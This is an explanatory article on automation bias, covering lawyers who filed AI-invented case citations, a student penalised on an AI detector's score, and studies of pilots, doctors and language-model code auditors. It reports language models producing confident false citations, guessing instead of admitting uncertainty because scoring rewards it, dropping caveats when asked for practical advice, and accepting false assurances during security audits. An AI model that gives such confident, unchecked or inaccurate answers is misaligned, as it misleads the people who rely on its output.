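# Relying on AI output and AI-detector verdicts without checking them

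## Automated verdicts, automation bias and the parallel in brief

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits, but it now matters to anyone who works with text. People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions and draft documents. They also use AI detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A user of either can accept a wrong result without checking it, and the mistake may harm someone else.

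### Two cases

In June 2025 the lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief in a New York federal court for Affable Avenue, a company facing a trademark suit. Of the 60 cases the brief cited, 14 did not exist. Judge Failla concluded in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Feldman had misused AI and had never properly verified the citations. He said he ran the brief through several AI programs and did not fully cite-check it himself. Two later filings, made after the errors had come to light, also contained false citations. In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. The closing part of her opinion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), relies on an old rule that binds a party to its lawyer's acts.

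At Adelphi University, also in New York State, a professor gave the first-year student Orion Newby a zero for an essay submitted in November 2024, after the detection service Turnitin returned an AI score of 100%. The university recorded a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second alleged offence could have meant expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Newby denied using AI to write the essay and pointed to two other detectors that had put the chance of AI writing at 0%, but the university refused his appeal. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Marber (2026) annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason", but did not rule on who had written the essay. Newby's family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs, according to EdScoop.

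Feldman and the Adelphi staff each took a result from a program whose workings they could not inspect and issued it as their own judgement, Feldman as legal argument and the staff as a finding of misconduct. Each time, a person or company that had not chosen the tool suffered serious consequences, though this does not always happen. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that, in an Ohio dispute over four invented cases, a federal judge fined the lawyer $7,500 and declined to hold her client in contempt.

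The two cases also differ. Feldman used AI on his own work, while the university used it to judge someone else's. Failla found that Feldman had acted in bad faith because he knew of the risk or avoided learning of it. Nobody made that finding about the Adelphi professor, who had expected the university's integrity office to reach its own decision and later encouraged Newby to contest the result.

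### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is to follow a given text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who use it. When someone asks a question, the model calculates probabilities for the first fragment of an answer, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This basic procedure does not include checking statements against a record of what is true. Many chatbots can also search the web or a database before they answer and give the reader a link to open, but the model still composes its sentences in the same way.

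The procedure works best on regular patterns. Grammar, a lawyerly tone and the layout of a citation recur constantly in the training text, but the volume and page where a particular decision begins are arbitrary facts that may appear there once or not at all. Fluent prose is therefore poor evidence that a statement is true. For example, one of Feldman's later filings cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC* at "908 F.3d 49". The party names, volume, series and page are all in the proper form, but that page belongs to an opinion in an unrelated criminal appeal.

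Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat them as ordinary classification errors, since a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will sometimes produce invalid ones. They argue that training and testing make this worse by rewarding guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining even when *p* is tiny.

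In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote, Vempala proposes deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k*, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). Guessing therefore raises the expected score only above 50% confidence with a one-point penalty, and above 75% with a three-point penalty. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical, so it explains why confident errors should be expected but does not measure how often any chatbot makes them.

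A model's caveats are not a reliable guide to which answers are doubtful, because a caveat can be missing simply because of how the user put the question. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four leading models statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause, and framed the request either as academic scrutiny or as a call for practical advice. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the answers kept the appropriate caution under the academic framing, against 6.7% to 18.3% under the practical one. A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider the causal relationship restored the caution in most cases. All six scenarios concerned the adoption of AI in organisations, so the percentages may not carry over to other subjects.

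Success on hard problems does not guarantee success on easy ones. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because a system may answer expert-level science questions and still fail to count the objects in a picture. A human expert's good answer to a difficult question is usually a reason to trust their answer to a simpler one, but this inference is much weaker for a language model.

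### How a detector produces a flag

A detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Developers commonly build one by training a program on labelled examples of both kinds of writing until it can separate them. The program learns differences in style. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch names word choice, punctuation and sentence construction among the clues, including the word "delve" and frequent em dashes. Detectors weigh patterns across the whole text, so no single feature determines the result. Many also use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is.

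People write predictably too. CELT, the teaching centre of the University of Kentucky, notes that writers tend to use standard phrasing in definitions, boilerplate and descriptions of methods. It adds that some resemblance is unavoidable because developers built language models to emulate human writing. According to Callison-Burch, text from a language model's own training data also tends to be unusually predictable to that model. That could explain why one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had generated a passage that the science blogger Janelle Shane wrote in her 2019 book.

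A classifier gives each case a numerical score. Some products estimate the likelihood that AI produced all or part of a text, while others mark the text segment by segment. The vendor or the user then chooses a threshold, and a score above it becomes a flag, which means the detector classifies the text as AI-written. A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one, so there are four possible outcomes.

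| Who wrote the text | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| A person | False positive | True negative |
| A language model | True positive | False negative |

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags as AI-written. The false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold for flagging a text tends to lower the first rate and raise the second. Suppose a detector checks 100 human-written and 100 AI-written essays. At a low threshold it might flag 6 of the human essays and 90 of the AI essays, for a false-positive rate of 6% and a false-negative rate of 10%. At a higher threshold it might flag 1 human essay and 70 AI essays, and the rates become 1% and 30%. The software cannot determine which setting is better, because that depends on the harm each error does. The Authors Guild, quoted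 by NPR, says that an author can lose a contract and a reputation because of a false positive, while the publishing industry can lose its readers' trust because of a false negative.

Both rates are calculated from texts whose authorship is already known. A professor with a flagged text wants to know whether AI wrote it. The probability that it did depends partly on the base rate, the share of all examined texts that are AI-written, so a false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of flags are correct.

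The table also assumes that every text has one kind of author, human or AI. CELT notes that a score cannot distinguish an AI-generated paragraph from one that a student drafted and then tidied with an AI tool. An institution has to decide which of these it forbids before it can count a flag as right or wrong.

### Validation and verification

"Checking" an automated result can mean validation or verification. Validation is measuring how often a tool is right on cases whose true answer the tester already knows. Verification is comparing one particular output with something other than the tool that produced it.

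In one example of validation, a study published in June 2026 and described by NPR tested four detectors on 160 academic papers. The papers were human-written, AI-written, a mixture of the two, or AI text that a person had rewritten. Pangram, the most consistently accurate detector, identified the use of AI in 37 of the 40 mixed papers and 37 of the 40 rewritten ones, a false negative rate of 7.5% in each group. These rates don't show how often it would flag an innocent writer. Even a complete set of error rates could not establish whether the ghostwriter Sally McGraw had herself written the sample that several detectors flagged. Her prospective client would have needed evidence about the sample.

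A legal citation is easy to verify. Failla repeats an appeals court's rule that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that these exist. A lawyer who looks for the cited case and reads it does not need to know the chatbot's error rate. An AI detector's flag cannot be checked as directly. CELT contrasts detectors with older similarity checkers, which search for copied wording and can point to the matching document. A detector can support its result only with its own statistics, so anyone verifying a flag needs other evidence, such as the writer's drafts.

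Verifying a tool's output requires evidence that the tool did not produce and that would not be wrong for the same reason. Running more software is tempting but may not provide that evidence, since two detectors that learned from similar collections of text may well misjudge the same unusual writer. Feldman described putting his brief through the research platform vLex, then a citation checker called Paxton AI, then AI once more. Newby's parents checked one detector's verdict with two others. Scores of 100% and 0% for the same essay cannot both be right, so their results showed that something had gone badly wrong, but not which tool had erred.

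### Automation bias and its two errors

CELT defines automation bias as a tendency to regard machine output as more accurate or authoritative than it is. The definition at the head of this section is broader because it describes conduct rather than belief, so it includes people who know a tool is unreliable and still use its output instead of checking for themselves. CELT itself warns that users who are aware of a detector's limitations may treat its results as definitive.

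Relying on automated output without checking it leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on output that is wrong, as when a lawyer cites an invented case in a filing or a university punishes a student for an essay the student wrote. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Feldman gave this explanation when a co-defendant's lawyer first challenged him, writing that his tools "did not flag the inaccuracies". A teacher who stops reading an essay closely because a detector did not flag it risks the same error.

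People make these errors, whereas the table lists errors made by detectors. A detector's false positive harms nobody until someone acts on it. A professor who punishes a student on a flag alone and happens to be right has made no commission error, but has relied on the tool as heavily as one who is wrong. A correct decision is therefore only weak evidence that the professor used the tool properly.

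The idea comes from research on pilots in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how crews used the computerised aids then spreading through airliner cockpits. These aids monitored the aircraft's systems, issued warnings and recommended actions. They were meant to supplement the crew's own monitoring of the instruments, but Mosier and Skitka worried that crews would let the aids replace it. They divided the resulting mistakes into omissions and commissions. Later reviews, which Okumura summarises, extended the subject to medicine and military systems and linked skipped checks to limited attention, especially under heavy mental load. Okumura adds that language models, unlike the older aids, give a fluent explanation with every recommendation, which makes the advice seem more credible. A professor with a detector's score must also look elsewhere for evidence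 to check it against, while a pilot who doubted a warning could look at other gauges in the cockpit.

### Questions for someone holding an automated verdict

Someone who must act on an automated result, or judge a person who did, needs to answer these questions in order:

1. What exactly does the output assert, and can anyone check that assertion directly?
2. How often is the tool right on cases like this one, and who measured it?
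3. Given those rates and the base rate, how probable is it that this particular result is correct?
4. What independent evidence is there, and does it agree with the tool?
5. Does the person reviewing the result have the time, information and authority to overturn it?
6. Who will give reasons for the decision, hear an appeal and answer for a mistake?

A reader can usually settle whether a citation exists at question 1, by looking for the case, but assessing a detector's flag normally requires all six questions. If nobody has tested the detector on comparable writing, there are no reliable figures for question 3, and the decision has to rest on the independent evidence.

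## Why people accept an automated answer without checking it

People skip checks for several reasons, and more than one may contribute to the same mistake. Checking takes effort and attention that other work also needs. Users may also see less need to check when a tool has often been right, its answer reads well, or they expect a colleague to review it. Psychologists have tested these explanations since the 1990s, first in flight simulators and lately with medical AI and chatbots, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

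### The simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and the figures. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

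Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that came without a prompt. Students who had never had the aid missed only 0.18 (3%) of the same events, so the misses were not simply due to a dull or difficult task. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

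These students followed the aid even when better evidence contradicted it, although they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

Skitka's figures show that students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. The abstract of the 1999 article emphasises that students without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated that result as a warning about cockpit design, but it was true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid got about 6 fewer of those right, and about 11 more of the 88 events it handled properly. Each failure therefore reduced the number of correct responses by roughly four times as much as each success increased it. If the students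 had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

### The effort a check costs

Accepting an answer often takes one click, while rejecting it may mean working out what is wrong and supplying something better. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that extra work on 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online work platform. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas emissions figure above it, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them to control the errors. Some participants, chosen at random, also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

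People who had to enter a replacement for each figure they rejected let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other factors. The extra work made people more likely to agree with the supposed AI, but it did not make them less accurate on these tables. Bengio and colleagues are right to cite the experiment as evidence that people correct AI errors less often when doing so takes effort, but they leave out the accuracy result.

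Some checks fail because the person lacks the knowledge to carry them out. In one experiment, participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the task's definitions. They spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on right ones, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. They seem to have missed errors more because they couldn't find them than because they didn't look.

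*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI output the harder it is to confirm independently. Relying on AI may also make later checks harder by eroding skill. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

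Effort cannot explain everything, however. Looking up a court case is easy, and Feldman still filed 14 that did not exist.

### Divided attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Psychologists had usually treated the two problems separately. The review found that complacency arises when someone has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Its model explains automation bias in a similar way. A person who leaves a task to the machine turns their attention elsewhere, and so may never take in the information that would expose a failure.

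Someone may follow wrong advice without opening the other evidence, after reading and discounting it, or after looking at it without taking it in. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots in simulated flights tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A lawyer or professor who sincerely reports having looked at the evidence could be making the same mistake.

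The evidence on workload does not fit the theory neatly. In the students' simulator, those who had the aid followed the target no better and rated the work just as difficult, although the aid should have freed attention for following the target. Time pressure had a limited effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert moved from one side of a 25% cut-off to the other to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these assessments and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

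Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' errors were larger under pressure. The study reports these results without a statistical test. The 7% also understates the risk from any one piece of bad advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

### A run of correct outputs

Someone who has watched a tool succeed many times has some reason to trust it, but a short run of successes proves little. A tool that is wrong one time in ten will still get ten cases in a row right about 35% of the time. A user who never checks has even weaker evidence, because they can't tell correct answers from errors they didn't notice.

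*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that used a run of correct suggestions to establish trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

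Every radiologist saw the same opening run, so the experiment cannot show how much of the large drop the run caused. Beck and colleagues did vary the opening, making the first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. They found no meaningful difference in how people handled the remaining seven, though three examples may have been too few to change anyone's mind. They also cite earlier work in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Early success probably increases reliance in some settings, but researchers have not established how long a run it takes.

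### Fluent and confident presentation

An answer that comes with reasons can seem to have been checked already. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers included explanations, people rated them more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on the wrong ones. When the answers included links to sources, people relied less on the wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to assess.

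People may also enjoy using a tool that leads them to worse decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment in which participants used either a conventional search engine or one built on a language model to choose between cars. Participants found the language model more satisfying to use, even when their decisions were less accurate.

An explanation adds content as well as fluency, so these results do not isolate the effect of polished prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. If it does, the problem is serious, because in Okumura's experiment asking for practical advice was enough to remove most of a model's caveats. A detector may give only a score, with no supporting argument, as when Turnitin gave Newby's essay 100%. People might trust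 a number because it is precise, but experiments on chatbot explanations cannot establish that.

### The belief that someone else has checked

Organisations often add a second person, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. In a separate simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to flag, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them.

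Each crew member may have relied on the other to look, but the experiment did not measure that belief, and both may have trusted the aid for the same reason. The experiment did establish that a second person gives little protection if both people have the same aid and neither has a distinct job. At Adelphi, the professor relied on an integrity office whose finding began with the same detector score. Feldman's supposed second readers were other programs.

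### How far wrong advice misleads experts

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the reported automation bias comes from participants with no stake in the answer, who have no reason to review the advice properly. It found that five of the studies reporting the bias had recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of it, or none.

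Recent medical trials show that expertise does not fully protect people from accepting wrong automated answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

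Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the errors did not lower scores in those three cases, the adjusted difference in the other three was about 28 points.

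The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* made this comparison in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The Pakistani trial also did not include wrong advice from a human colleague, so some of the effect may be deference to advice from any source. The size of the effect can also change. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a gain of 7.6 points from displaying warning signals beside each recommendation.

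People who follow bad advice may not feel that anything has gone wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* followed 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so students seemed to notice that the AI had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. The study did not assign AI use at random, but its before-and-after comparison is enough to support this limited conclusion.

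*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary practice that tested for automation bias and found none. Researchers compared specialists' notes on patients whom a chatbot had interviewed beforehand with notes on patients it had not, and a classifier did barely better than chance at telling them apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias, because the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's reports and a doctor can adopt a wrong conclusion in their own words.

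### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of distrusting and overriding automated advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. An August 2026 Medical Economics article on doctors and AI says that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

A large gap between what a tool can do and what its users achieve may be a sign that they are rejecting good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors written cases to diagnose, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, and that the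 model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access missed most of this potential benefit, perhaps because they rejected good advice or because their questions did not draw it out.

People are less willing to use a tool after seeing it make mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

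If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen, each use was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the error rate. Participants bid less than the tool was worth at every error rate, and the shortfall was by far the largest for the most accurate version. Their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20, so they lowered their bids in response to errors, but not by enough. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill or disliked the risk of losing money.

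Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to make people warier than failures on hard ones would, but the difference was small and not significant. This matters for language models because their abilities are uneven.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are compatible because both depend on whether users see the system's errors. In the diagram experiment, every failure was visible as soon as the result appeared. A court case invented by a chatbot looks real until someone searches for it, so a lawyer can use the chatbot for months without seeing the errors that would put them off. A teacher who learns of one notorious false positive may then ignore a detector that is often right.

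Distrust can improve accuracy without any better checking. Among the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment who had also answered a survey about AI, those with more negative attitudes were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so a tendency to reject figures would raise accuracy. The same tendency would lower accuracy with a tool that is right 95% of the time. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance. A user can doubt an answer and still use it, or reject it without finding out whether it was wrong.

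### When a language model does the checking

A busy user may be tempted to hand the check to another program. In October 2026, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao) examined how language models auditing code for security flaws treat the findings of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Liu and Gao took pairs of functions (short units of code), one with a known flaw and the other with that flaw repaired. They gave each function to a model with notes from the analyser and asked for a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe". In total, they ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs, using eleven model configurations from four Chinese developers.

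Some notes were false assurances that a flawed function contained a safety check it lacked, and others were false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it contained. Liu and Gao compared each kind with true notes about the same operations in the code, so that only the truth of the note differed.

The harm came from false assurances. One model, deepseek-chat, detected 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. False alarms made it more accurate on repaired functions, raising the share it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. Its written answers suggest why. It typically responded to an alarm by going to the line in question, finding the check and rejecting the note, but it more often repeated an assurance and moved on. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

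Liu and Gao measured the asymmetry by how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

*A* = [*P*(safe | false assurance) − *P*(safe | true notes)] − [*P*(vulnerable | false alarm) − *P*(vulnerable | true notes)]

They calculated the first bracket on flawed functions and the second on repaired ones. *A* is zero if a model follows both kinds of false note equally. They then fixed the hypothesis and analysis before testing seven new models. False assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. *A* was positive for six of the seven models, with a mean of 0.16 across all seven (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). The exception, kimi-k2.6, called nearly every function vulnerable regardless of the notes.

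The models could often have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It also refuted 45% of the true warnings, so a model asked to check claims can reject too many as well as too few. Adding instructions to the audit prompt did not reliably help. The best wording raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points at first, but by only 7 points on new code, a gain that was not statistically significant. Verifying the claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones had failed raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs. A second model gained 6 points, which could have been due to chance.

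These results are a reason not to pass one tool's all-clear to a language model and treat the model's agreement as confirmation. If a citation checker reports no problems, a model given this report with the brief may stop looking for errors. It is better to withhold the report and give the model each citation with the material needed to test it. The experiment covered single functions in two programming languages, with notes that the researchers had written to be refutable, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

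The results are even less encouraging for AI detectors. The models did well against false alarms because the missing evidence was in the code. An essay contains no line that proves who wrote it, so a model that reviews a detector's flag has nothing comparable to find. People also may not check alarms as these models did. The students in the flight simulator followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions even though they had an accurate gauge or map in front of them.

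### Evidence on people who use detectors

No experiments appear to have directly tested how people respond to AI detectors' verdicts. The 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate include none, but their review concerns conversational AI and might not have included such experiments. The experiments on automation bias described above tested students, pilots, online workers and medical staff. None tested teachers deciding whether to report a student, editors deciding whether to reject a manuscript or moderators deciding whether to remove a post, so applying the findings to these groups is an inference.

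AI-detector flags are hard to verify, and people tend to defer more to automated answers that are harder to check. Teachers often mark many essays in one sitting, which divides their attention, and they may expect a misconduct office to catch their mistakes. But they know the student's earlier work, and they may take more care before making a serious accusation than people do in an online task. Publicity about false flags may also have made some teachers too ready to dismiss detectors.

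Court cases such as Newby's cannot show how often people accept a flag without checking it. A case reaches court only when someone acts on a flag and someone else objects, so there is no ruling when a teacher looks into a flag and drops the matter. Researchers could test this by giving teachers essays whose authorship the researchers know, with flags attached at random and the students' drafts available. They could then record how many teachers opened the drafts before deciding, and how much a false flag changed their decisions.

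## What can be checked in a model's answer and in a detector's verdict

A reader can look up a citation or quotation in a model's answer and redo a calculation. A detector's flag is harder to verify because it is a claim about how a text was written, and the finished text seldom contains conclusive evidence of that.

### Invented legal citations

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* recounts how a lawyer used ChatGPT for research in 2023 and cited cases that did not exist. The brief, filed in a passenger's injury lawsuit against an airline, *Mata v. Avianca*, cited six invented decisions. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and got the answer yes. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

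Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has kept a database of such cases since 2025. It grew from 149 cases that June to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and to 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

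Part of the fall may be temporary, because Charlotin may yet find more decisions from recent months. He probably found many of the older ones late. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for earlier years, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025.

*AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and some in which the use of AI remained an allegation. Charlotin does not try to cover every fake citation, and the count depends on judges noticing an error and writing about it. The total cannot be read as an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

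British totals also depend on what people count. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Some of those involved AI-generated witness statements rather than invented law.

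Looking up one reference would have prevented the error in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, which the High Court in London decided on 29 October 2026. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had recorded her reasons for continuing a case against a child, and the record referred three times to a 2024 decision called *R v J*. The court said in its judgment that "this decision does not exist" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). It did not explain how the citation got into the record. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer during an internet search.

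The reference gave a year, a court and a case number, so the prosecutor could have searched for it in a public database of judgments. If she had found nothing, she would have known that she had no judgment to read, although this would not quite have proved that the case was invented, because such databases have gaps. Instead, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the prosecutor's decision six days later. The error came to light only when the CPS disclosed the record to the child's lawyers, more than five months after the prosecutor had compiled it.

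Checking a citation means confirming both that the case exists and that it supports the proposition it is cited for. The prosecutor said that she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009, and the child's lawyers answered that her propositions were not in that one either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome, which depended on whether the principles in the record were wrong in law. They rejected the criticisms of those principles. Whether a citation is genuine does not settle whether the statement of law attached to it is correct.

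A court can deal with an invented citation without knowing who or what invented it. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two non-existent cases. The lawyer admitted she had not checked them sufficiently, but denied using generative AI to write that part. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, without determining where the citations had come from.

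Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI failures run by the firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. Anyone can confirm that the two cases are missing from the law reports. The tracker's entry is much harder to confirm because, like a detector's flag, it is a claim about how a text was written.

### What a check leaves open

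Even a simple check answers only the question that someone puts to it.

| What the output asserts | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A court decided a certain case | Find a copy of the decision | Whether it supports the point and is still good law |
| A source contains certain words | Compare them with the original | Whether the context changes their meaning |
| A list of figures has a certain total | Add the figures again | Whether the figures themselves are right |
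| A language model wrote this essay | Look for evidence of how the student wrote it | Whether the rules allowed any help the student had |

A model that searches a legal database before it answers needs the same checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools of this kind hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

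Checking every statement in a model's answer won't reveal what the model left out. For example, a model may cite ten real cases that support a lawyer's client but omit an eleventh that decides the matter the other way. A lawyer who only confirms the ten avoids a commission error but may make an omission error. To find the missing case, the lawyer would have to search separately for contrary authority.

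### The argument that nobody can verify a flag

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, argue that schools and universities should not use AI detectors at all. They accept that probabilistic tools such as spam filters and medical diagnostics can be useful, but object that, outside a controlled test, no external evidence can conclusively confirm whether a model wrote a flagged text. A professor with a flagged essay and its score cannot tell from them whether the flag is correct.

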